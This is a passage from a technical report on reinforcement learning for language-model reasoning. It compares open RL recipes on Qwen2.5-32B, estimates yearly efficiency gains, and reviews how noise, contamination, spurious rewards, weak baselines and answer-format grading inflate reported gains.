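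The changes in AIME coverage are too small to support a conclusion, since each year's test has only 30 questions. Maths RL lowered coverage on AIME 2024 because the trained model failed two questions that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once, in 1,024 attempts per question. It raised coverage on AIME 2025 because the trained model solved two questions that the base model had not, one of them only once. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for each year, so chance could easily explain both changes. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few of 1,024 attempts may be right by luck.

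RL can remove abilities as well as strengthen them, and some changes on individual problems are too large to be chance. The base model solved a CodeContests problem about summing differences between pairs of numbers in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and code, it never solved the problem, because every program it wrote was too slow. Gemma failed a BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts before RL but solved it 749 times afterwards.

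To look for new strategies directly, Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by solution method. They used 16 answers per question from before RL on mathematics and 16 from after. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a method that the base model uses 1% of the time will be missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time.

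They argue that RL can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often the model chooses each strategy. Raising the probability of a rare but valid strategy widens coverage, and suppressing one narrows it. But their theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot represent the invention of a new one. It shows that Pass@1024 can rise without new strategies, but leaves open whether RL sometimes creates them.

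The *IsoCompute Playbook* adds evidence that the effect of using more rollouts depends on problem difficulty. On easy problems, more rollouts mainly increased the share that the model solved in all four of four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly increased the share that it solved at least once in four. On a set where the base model had failed all 128 attempts at each problem, very large groups of rollouts led the model to solve more problems at least once but made it less consistent. RL may therefore look like sharpening on one benchmark and expansion on another, even with the same algorithm.

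### How far RL could go on each reading

If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, Pass@1 after RL is limited to roughly the base model's Pass@N for some large N. On AIME 2024, Qwen has plenty of room to improve, since its Pass@1 after RL is 44% at best and the base model's Pass@1024 is 90%. On BoxNet, the base model reaches only 34%. RL would then mostly save inference compute, because one attempt after training replaces many attempts and a way to pick the right one. Better algorithms would reach the limit with less compute, but each gain would leave less room for further gains, and raising the limit would take a better base model. Scout's higher ceiling fits this account.

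If RL adds ability, the ceiling also depends on the recipe, the training problems and the rollout length, so developers could keep raising it without a new base model. The higher ceilings from longer rollouts and larger batches fit this reading, but they also fit the first reading, since a longer rollout lets a model finish solutions it already knew how to start.

The distinction is partly one of degree. A language model gives nearly every possible text some small probability, so almost no solution is strictly new. In the Gemma example, zero successes in 1,024 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the base model's success rate was below about 0.29%. RL raised it to 73%, an increase of at least 250 times on a problem that almost nobody could have solved by sampling from the base model. Training on other problems can also make rare strategies more common, so the base model's Pass@1024 is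 not a firm limit. On BoxNet, Pass@1024 rose after training.

The practical limit for a developer may be the compute needed to find the first correct rollouts. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 about 40% of the time. Problems with much lower success rates give almost no signal at any practical group size. Progress on them would have to come from better exploration, a stronger base model, or easier problems that teach the right strategies. These would raise the model's performance ceiling, while most of the changes in ScaleRL, once combined, only affected how quickly the model approached it.

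## How much compute open recipes need to reach a fixed score

If most recipe changes only affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling, progress should reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Many groups have published RL recipes since early 2025, when they began trying to reproduce DeepSeek's R1. The recipes that are easiest to compare date from those first months. Four of them start from the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base, and report Pass@1 on the same test, AIME 2024.

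### Four recipes on one base model

DeepSeek applied its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47%. Other groups struggled to match this, probably because DeepSeek's report left out important details. ByteDance's first attempt, with plain GRPO, reached only 30%, but by March 2025 *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) had reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. In April, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan et al., 2025), from an overlapping ByteDance team, matched DAPO's score in 60% as many steps and reached 60.4% within 5,000 steps. The same month, *SRPO* (Kwaipilot team, Kuaishou, 2025) reported 50% in about a tenth of DeepSeek's steps.

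A training step is one update of the weights, and developers choose how many rollouts go into it, so SRPO's tenfold reduction in steps is not a tenfold reduction in compute. SRPO used 8,192 rollouts per update, while DeepSeek used 512 for R1-Zero. The table below assumes that DeepSeek also used 512 for the Qwen model and ran about 10,000 updates, as SRPO's comparison implies. The DAPO and VAPO counts follow from the ratios that ByteDance reports.

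| Recipe | Published | AIME 2024 | Updates | Rollouts per update | Rollouts trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method | January 2025 | 47% | About 10,000 | 512 | 5.1 million |
| DAPO | March 2025 | 50% | About 5,000 | 512 | 2.6 million |
| VAPO, on matching DAPO | April 2025 | 50% | About 3,000 | 512 | 1.5 million |
| VAPO, at its best | April 2025 | 60.4% | Up to 5,000 | 512 | Up to 2.6 million |
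| SRPO | April 2025 | 50% | Over 1,000 | 8,192 | Over 8.2 million |

By this count, SRPO trained on at least 1.6 times as many rollouts as DeepSeek. It may have generated fewer tokens, though, because it limited answers to 10,000 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 for most of its training. Updates that use more rollouts are also less noisy, so each one can change the model more. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues got the best results when they raised it in proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts per update.

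DAPO and VAPO trained only on mathematics, so some of DAPO's advantage over DeepSeek may come from specialising in the subject of the test. SRPO trained on mathematics and code, and compares its results with those of DeepSeek's run in both subjects.

### How the new recipes change GRPO

One of DAPO's changes is to raise GRPO's upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%, while leaving the lower limit alone. With the 20% limit, if a token had a 1% chance when the model wrote its rollouts, training stops pushing that chance up once it reaches 1.2%, until the next round of sampling. A rare but useful step, such as stopping to check a result, therefore takes at least 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50%, compared with 16 under the higher limit. Without the change, the model's answers to a problem quickly became almost identical, which left little to learn from.

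DAPO also gives every token in the batch the same weight. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns too little from good long answers and is barely penalized for long, rambling ones. DAPO also stops treating answers that hit the length limit as simply wrong, since the reasoning may have been sound up to that point. It applies a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

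The Dr. GRPO recipe corrects the same length bias and a second one, as hungleai explains in *Improving LLM Reasoning with RL Post-Training*. The second bias comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With eight rollouts per group, a group with one correct answer has 66% of the total weight of a group with four. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which lowers the figure to 44%.

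Researchers have not settled how much weight to give hard problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives more weight to correct answers on hard problems, which takes fewer than 30 lines of code on top of DAPO.

VAPO brings back PPO's second model, the predictor that GRPO had removed, so each token gets its own advantage. Plain PPO collapsed to short answers with no reasoning and scored 5%. VAPO trains the predictor for 50 steps before using it to guide the main model. It also changes how far the final score reaches back through the answer. In plain PPO the score fades by 5% per token, so only 0.6% of it is left after 100 tokens. VAPO slows the fading in proportion to the answer's length, so the score reaches back over roughly the last 5% of the answer. For a 10,000-token answer that is about 500 tokens, compared with about 20 in plain PPO.

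Each change's contribution is hard to determine. Adding the higher clipping limit raised DAPO's score by 2 points, but removing it lowered VAPO's by 14. The losses from removing VAPO's seven changes one at a time add up to 123 points, although the full recipe is only 55 points better than plain PPO. Several changes seem to be needed together to prevent a collapse, so removing any one of them also loses much of the benefit of the others.

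### Spending less on rollouts

DAPO's largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding every group whose rollouts all have the same score and sampling until the batch is full. The discarded rollouts still use compute. The Kwaipilot team found that nearly half of the groups in its own GRPO training had the same score for every rollout. If DAPO discards the same share, it generates nearly two groups for each one it trains on, or 5.1 million rollouts instead of 2.6 million, which is as many as DeepSeek used. DAPO would then mainly save time. The DAPO team reports that the extra sampling hardly affected training time, because sampling time depends mostly on the longest answers, and that the model needed fewer steps.

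SRPO filters problems by past results to avoid many of the wasted rollouts. After each pass through them, it drops those the model solved in every attempt but keeps those the model always failed, since they may become solvable later. The recipe scored 44.3% without this filter and 50.0% with it.

Asynchronous generation reduces the time each training step spends waiting for its longest rollouts. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that trained models to reason in Cantonese, generation took 87% of a typical step for the larger model. The average rollout was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. If all the rollouts start together and the step waits for the longest, the average slot on a chip is busy for only 23% of the generation time. Refilling each slot as soon as it becomes free could cut the whole step to about a third of its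 length. The actual gain would be smaller, because the last few rollouts run faster once the others have finished. PipelineRL, which Khatri and colleagues found much faster in their experiments, refills slots in this way.

Low-rank adapters reduce the compute needed for updates. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used 100 problems to train adapters to imitate RL-trained models. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the original models. With the adapters, the original models matched the RL-trained ones on two mathematics tests. But adapters don't speed up generation. For CantoneseLLM's smaller model, generation took 81% of each step, so training would run at most 1.24 times as fast even if updates took no time.

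Akgül and colleagues therefore dropped the RL loop as well. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, has the base model write 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and keeps 50 problems that the model answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. It then trains an adapter once on those answers, concentrating on the tokens where the base model was most uncertain. This takes 3,000 rollouts, compared with about 820,000 for SimpleRL-Zoo, an open GRPO recipe from March 2025.

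They justify this by comparing RL-trained models with their base models. The most likely next token differs at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the RL-trained model's top token is nearly always among the base model's top five. When they inserted the trained model's token wherever the two differed, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result is close to guaranteed, because with no randomness in sampling, a base model corrected at every difference writes out the trained model's answer. ReasonMaxxer's own scores are stronger evidence.

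### Extrapolating the weights

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, try to skip the later part of training. They take the change that RL has made to each weight matrix, ΔW, and split it into components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The change that reinforcement learning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of components, each the product of two vectors multiplied by a size. In the AlphaRL experiments, the largest component alone, scaled up to the size of the whole change, gave about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on average. Its direction also changed almost linearly during training. AlphaRL runs the early part of training, measures this trend and extrapolates to the final weights. The reported speed-up is up to 2.5 times, while keeping more than 96% of the final performance.

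The 96% is a ratio of accuracies, so a base model that scores half as well as the trained one is at 50% before training starts. The last few points also take the most compute. Suppose the full run would score 50%, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15.5 points, as on OpenAI's o3 chart. Stopping after 40% of the run would give about 44%, and extrapolating from there would give about 48%, which is 96% of the full run's score. An ordinary run would reach 48% after using 74% of the compute, so extrapolating reduces the compute needed for that score by a factor of about 1.9. AlphaRL predicts where the existing recipe would have ended up, so it should not raise the highest score that recipe can reach.

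Cai and colleagues expect their speed-up to multiply with other speed-ups, but it may not. Filtering, for example, gets more out of the early steps, which may leave fewer steps for extrapolation to skip.

### A yearly rate from matched runs

DAPO and VAPO are the best-matched pair of recipes, with the same base model, test and number of rollouts per update, and several developers in common. VAPO needed 60% as many updates as DAPO to score 50%, a 1.67-fold gain in four weeks. Compounded over a year, that pace would give a gain of about 780-fold.

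The number of updates fell by a factor of 3.3 between DeepSeek's method and VAPO, a slightly longer span of about twelve weeks. If that pace had continued, the number would have fallen by a factor of roughly 200 in a year, and by April 2026 Qwen2.5-32B would have needed about 7,700 rollouts to reach 50%. DAPO generates more rollouts than that in a single round of sampling, and no published recipe comes close to needing so few.

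Some of the early gain only recovered what DeepSeek already knew. Plain GRPO reached 30% at ByteDance and DeepSeek's version reached 47%, so 17 of the 20 points that DAPO added closed that gap. If nothing had improved after April 2025, the gain for the whole year would be 3.3 times. VAPO also has to train a second model. If updates take a fifth of the compute and the second model doubles the compute for updates, the gain falls to 2.8 times. VAPO's answers were also longer than DAPO's, which would lower the gain further.

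Akgül and colleagues provide a comparison of two recipes fourteen months apart. They retested public models from several recipes under the same conditions and estimated what each would cost to train. Most estimates use rental prices from April 2026, so falling chip prices do not affect the comparison for most of these recipes. The cost of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a PPO recipe, is estimated from its training scripts because its developers did not publish training times.

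| Base model | Recipe | Published | Training cost | Average of six maths tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | | | 35.1% | 4.6% |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | March 2025 | $600 | 41.0% | 8.8% |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | $6,300 | 48.5% | 12.1% |
| | ReasonMaxxer | May 2026 | $5 | 47.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | | | 35.3% | 1.7% |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | March 2025 | $5,737 | 40.9% | 6.7% |
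| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | $103,000 | 43.6% | 6.7% |
| | ReasonMaxxer | May 2026 | $25 | 44.0% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | None | | | 31.9% | 9.2% |
| | DeepScaleR | Early 2025 | $4,500 | 34.0% | 7.5% |
| | Open-RS3 | March 2025 | $42 | 31.4% | 7.9% |
| | ReasonMaxxer | May 2026 | $4 | 40.1% | 11.7% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer beats SimpleRL-Zoo on all six tests at 1/120 of the cost, a gain of about 60 times a year. The same calculation gives about 100 times on the 32B model. These figures depend heavily on the baseline recipe. SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero came out in the same month, but their costs differ by a factor of 10 on the 7B model and 18 on the 32B model. ReasonMaxxer also falls slightly short of Open-Reasoner-Zero's average on the 7B model, so its gain at that target is undefined.

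The AIME scores in the table are also suspiciously low. Akgül and colleagues measured 6.7% for Open-Reasoner-Zero on Qwen2.5-32B, while the VAPO paper describes Open-Reasoner-Zero's performance as comparable to that of GRPO and DAPO, which score between 30% and 50% on the same base model. The DeepScaleR report describes its model in the title as surpassing o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on AIME 2024 in OpenAI's tests, but DeepScaleR scores only 7.5% here. The prompts may explain part of the difference. For the R1-Distill models, the instructions ask for "a concise solution", which discourages the long reasoning they learned through RL. ReasonMaxxer may therefore need little compute to get the gains available from short answers, but the table cannot show whether it could take a model to 50% or 60% on AIME.

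### Why the range is so wide

Few pairs of runs use the same base model and test, and fewer still report compute in the same unit. SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-weight run and *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe that trains a 9-billion-weight model to search for information, both used about 100 steps of RL. SimpleRL-Zoo took 240 GPU-hours, about one GPU-second per rollout. Glasseek generated only 12,800 rollouts but took 1,536 GPU-hours, about seven GPU-minutes per rollout, because a search agent takes many steps in each rollout. Cheng, Xie and colleagues count compute in rollouts because developers cannot predict the number of tokens in advance. This works for planning a run, but by that count Glasseek would appear to use 1/64 as much compute as SimpleRL-Zoo, although it took over six times as many GPU-hours.

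Published figures also usually cover only the final run. CantoneseLLM's main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. *Olmo 3* reports trying four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning alone, each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. A recipe that works the first time saves this compute, but a count of steps doesn't include the saving. VAPO reports that none of its runs crashed and that three repeats all peaked at 60% to 61%. That reliability may be worth as much to a developer as the shorter run.

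AIME 2024 has become less useful for comparing recipes. It has only 30 questions, so the 3 points between DeepSeek's 47% and DAPO's 50% are worth about one question. The Olmo 3 report lists scores of 80.6% for its own 32-billion-weight reasoning model, 80.8% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size and 86.3% for another Qwen 3 variant. These models miss only four to six questions, which leaves little room to measure improvement from a better recipe. Their training also involved much more than RL on a raw base model. A 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 70.3%, 10 points above VAPO, without any RL of its own. Once developers could start from such models, they had less reason to extend the series that began with Qwen2.5-32B.

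The matched runs therefore suggest that catch-up progress in RL recipes reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed score by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. The lower bound treats the gains of early 2025 as a full year's progress. The upper bound comes from a low-compute method at low scores and a starting point that used a lot of compute. Neither bound accounts for overlap between training and test data, weak baselines or noise.

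The lower part of the range looks more likely. In August 2026 *Learning from Hard Prompts* still trained on DAPO's 17,000 problems, with the same group size of 16, and compared its results with GRPO and DAPO. Researchers often reuse an old set-up to keep results comparable, but they would be less likely to do so if newer recipes needed only a hundredth of the compute.

A rate near the lower bound would match the pre-training rate of about 3 times a year and Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 times for post-training. The comparison is loose because the pre-training figure averages more than a decade of models, while VAPO's gain covers three months and two companies. A threefold gain in RL efficiency also saves less of the total compute. For a model whose RL takes 10% as much compute as its pre-training, it would cut total training compute by about 6%, while the same gain in pre-training would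 cut it by about 61%. The savings would be equal only if RL used as much compute as pre-training.

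## What replications and ablations did to the reported gains

The estimate of 3 to 60 times a year relies on published scores. Since early 2025, several teams have re-tested open RL models or retrained them with part of the recipe changed, and many reported gains have shrunk. Small errors in scores matter because scores rise slowly with RL compute. On OpenAI's o3 chart, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15.5 points on AIME. At that slope, an error of 3 points is equivalent to 1.6 times the compute, and an error of 10 points to 4.4 times.

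### Noise on a 30-question test

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 questions, the standard error of a single run is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

About a third of runs will land more than 9 points from the true score. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 13 points, so a reported gain of 3 points is weak evidence of a real improvement.

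Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8.

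A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. This is less than the 9.1-point standard error for a score near 50% on 30 questions because the model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.8, so a 3-point gain is only about one standard error. More runs can't remove the error from the choice of 30 questions, which accounts for the rest of the 9.1 points.

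Noise alone would not bias the estimated rate, but selective reporting biases it upward. If a team tests five equally good versions once each and publishes the best, the published score will be about 7 points too high on average. At the o3 slope, that looks like a threefold efficiency gain.

### Re-tests of the open models

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested released RL models and their starting models under the same conditions, with ten runs per model on AIME and three on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

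| Starting model | RL recipe | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| | FastCuRL | +3.0 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| | DeepScaleR | +2.9 | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | +12.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| | LIMR | +12.2 | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| | Oat-Zero | +15.1 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | +13.3 | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | +19.3 | +16.4 | +15.7 |

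The gains of 10 to 15 points that the developers of the Open-RS models had reported on several tests did not replicate. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba had released the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests. AIME 2025 was also harder for these models, but that does not fully explain the pattern. Oat-Zero gained 0.4 logits on AIME 2024. The same gain on AIME 2025 would have raised its score from 8.7% to about 12.4%, but the measured score was 8.8%.

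They conclude that Alibaba's fine-tuned "Instruct" version generally beats RL on these base models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this is true on MATH-500, where the Instruct model scores 82.9% and the best RL model scores 79.4%. But on AIME 2024, all three RL models beat the Instruct model, scoring 22.7% to 30.7% while it scores 15.7%.

The choice of prompt can even reverse a result. DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points above its starting model on AIME 2024 in these re-tests, but below it when Akgül and colleagues asked for concise solutions. The 60-fold upper estimate also comes from their study.

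### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, changed only the reward when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
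| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that this training brought out. One such ability is reasoning in Python code, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B often does even though it cannot run the code. Before training, its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. If both accuracies stayed the same, that shift would raise the score to 57.6%, which would account for about 8 of the 21 points gained.

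In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, pushes that make a token more likely should cancel pushes that make it less likely. But if a token starts with an 85% chance and the clipping limit is 20%, downward pushes stop at 68%, while the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Tokens the model already favours therefore tend to become more likely whatever the reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option the starting model preferred, but REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not.

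The effect depends heavily on the model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues also re-ran two published methods, training on a single example and training on the model's own majority-vote answers. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but mostly gave no gains on the others.

### Contaminated base models

A base model is contaminated if its pre-training text included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems, but for none in two newer tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest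 for 3.8% of MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2024.

One test of whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance. However, long arithmetic is a narrow test, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, so contamination was not the only difference from the MATH-500 experiments.

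Other results suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two of the types of logic puzzle they tested, although that model almost never reasons in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Its training problems are not from the sources Alibaba listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though that list may be incomplete. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces recall to particular layers, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which genuine learning would also produce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

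Contamination makes measured progress faster than real progress, for two reasons. A model needs little training to start giving answers it has memorised, so a recipe that uses little compute can reach a target score without teaching the model much. Newer base models may also have seen more of the old tests. If recall adds 10 points to a newer model's AIME score, comparing it with an uncontaminated older model would show a 4.4-fold efficiency gain even if the recipe had not improved.

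The recipes compared on Qwen2.5-32B all start from the same model, so the second problem does not affect them. The first might, since Wu and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B could complete 13% of AIME 2024 problems.

### Under-tuned baselines

A gain also looks larger when the base model's reported score is too low. In their 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared base-model scores from seven RL papers with official or standardised scores and found them too low in most of the papers. *Spurious Rewards* reported 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. If the base score is 64.3% and the final scores stay the same, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5 points, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

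The prompt probably explains much of this. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in Alibaba's chat template, a format the base model had not learned to use, lowered its scores substantially. On MATH-500, RL mostly brought the model back to what it scored without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues themselves describe a prompt unrelated to the task that raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training.

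A commenter on the essay objected that a better test set-up might have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points as well. Its authors agreed that all the models should be re-tested in the same set-up, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' developers had not released the trained weights. SimpleRL-Zoo's model, which Hochlehnert and colleagues could test, gained 12.6 points over the higher starting score.

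Unequal sampling can also weaken a baseline. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes papers that give the RL model many attempts per question and the base model only one or a few.

The older recipe is the important baseline for estimating yearly progress, and under-tuning it makes progress look much too fast. At the o3 slope, DAPO's 20-point gain over ByteDance's own plain GRPO is equivalent to using about 20 times the compute, but its 3-point gain over DeepSeek's version is equivalent to only about 1.6 times. Understating the base model's score exaggerates what RL adds, but it does not change the comparison between two recipes that start from that model.

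### Better base models credited to better RL

SimpleRL-Zoo applied nearly the same recipe to several base models. In the re-tests, its models score 0.3% on AIME 2024 when trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14.0% from Qwen2.5-7B and 22.7% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RL added 10.7 points to Qwen2.5-7B but only 2.0 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was stronger before RL. If these two results had come from different laboratories a year apart, the 8.7-point difference in final scores would look like a 3.6-fold gain in RL efficiency.

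Crediting post-training with gains that came from a better base model makes the estimated rate of progress too high for post-training and too low for pre-training. It does not affect an estimate for all training combined, which includes gains from better base models anyway. The error is hardest to avoid when comparing commercial models, because companies rarely publish scores for the base model.

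### Gains in answer format

Many grading programs find a model's final answer by looking for a box, a typesetting command that developers tell models to put around the answer. These programs can mark a base model wrong if it writes "the correct answer is B" without a box, so RL can raise the model's score just by teaching it to use the box.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the gain on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science came from answer format, using four pairs of models before and after RL on mathematics. Grading programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu regraded the same answers with a program that accepts a stated answer with or without a box, the gain fell to 4.0 points, which means 82% of the original gain came from format. When language models graded the answers instead, the share was 77%.

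On one science test, four public grading programs gave gains of 30.6, 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points for the same text. The result also depends on the prompt. A different prompt lowered the format share for one pair on one test from nearly 90% to 31%.

The same error affects mathematics, at least for small models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,200 problems. Only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained go beyond correcting the format, so it would be misleading to treat the result as a 1,200-fold gain in data efficiency.

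Lyu found almost no gain from formatting on mathematics for 7-billion-parameter models when the grader counted only boxed answers, because both versions already boxed nearly all the answers they stated. The two results may be compatible, since a weaker model may often fail to state any final answer, and a little training can fix that.

Lyu describes two other 2026 audits. Wang and Heckel used a short round of RL to adapt every model, including the base model, to each test's format and style. After that, the gap between the trained models and their base models largely disappeared. Chang and colleagues found that most of the mathematics gain under a strict grader came from that grader's scores catching up with a lenient grader's.

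Models make format gains early in training, with little compute, and only once. These gains inflate the first improvement from RL and make cheap recipes with low target scores look better than they are, which may apply to ReasonMaxxer's $5 runs. They matter much less when comparing two recipes that both train well past that stage. Lyu's test of DAPO supports this, as format accounted for only about 2% of the multiple-choice gain on Qwen2.5-32B (95% interval −19% to 20%).

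### Gains that held up

Some gains survived every check that these teams applied. On AIME 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0% to 15.7%, while Alibaba's Instruct version reached 7.3%. DeepScaleR's 8-point gain is nearly four times its standard error. Tu and colleagues re-tested ProRL's model on six mathematics tests and found scores from 9 points lower to 6 points higher than the published ones. The differences averaged almost zero, so the published scores were noisy but not inflated overall.

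In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a reward for correct answers also had a clear advantage over other rewards on AIME 2025 and was the only one that gave OLMo 2 models significant gains. On newly generated arithmetic, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, but it did not do the same for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

Cheng and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B the same mathematics training, and both models improved at mathematics. On many tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, so a gain on such tests with one base model is a poor guide to how the same training will affect another.

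### How to measure the rate

A proper measurement of algorithmic progress would apply two recipes, published about a year apart, to the same base models. These should come from at least two model families, because so many results hold only for Qwen. Researchers should check whether each base model can complete partial test questions, which would suggest that it saw them in training. They should preferably include a model with public training data, such as OLMo, so that they can search the data for leaked questions. The newer recipe's settings may depend on recent knowledge, so both recipes need the same tuning budget.

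Researchers should count the compute used for every generated rollout, including those that a filter discards, and for any second model. They should record scores throughout each run and compare the compute needed to reach several target scores, since the gain can change with the target. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement does not depend on information about the answers.

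The test should contain questions written after the base models' release. Detecting a 1.5-fold gain, which is about 2.7 points at the o3 slope, takes roughly 1,300 scored attempts per model, for example 130 questions with ten attempts each. This assumes the same spread between runs as in the AIME test above. AIME provides only 30 new questions a year, so most of the questions would have to come from other competitions or a problem generator. The researchers should grade the answers with two programs, including one that accepts unboxed answers.

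Repeating each training run matters as much as repeating the test. Khatri and colleagues estimated a margin of error of about 2 points for a ceiling, nearly as large as the 2.7-point gain, so one training run per recipe would leave the result uncertain however many questions the test had. An experiment with two recipes, two base models and three training runs of each combination would need 12 runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, as in the ScaleRL comparisons, it would take 192,000 GPU-hours before tuning. That is less than half of what Khatri and colleagues used in total, although they did most of their work on one small base model.

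## Experiments on distilling reasoning into small models

RL uses most of its compute to search for solutions that work. Distillation lets a student model skip much of that search by learning from a model that has already done it. Experiments since 2025 report that distillation takes between a tenth and a hundredth as much compute as RL, but most of these comparisons leave out the compute used to produce the teacher.

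### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on solutions written by the teacher, as DeepSeek did with solutions from R1. The developer needs only the text, not the teacher's weights.

A developer who can run the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. If the teacher writes "therefore", the probabilities show whether it gave that word a 95% chance or gave "but" a 40% chance, which the text alone does not. With enough text, training on the text and training on the probabilities push the student towards the same target, so the probabilities mainly let it learn from fewer examples.

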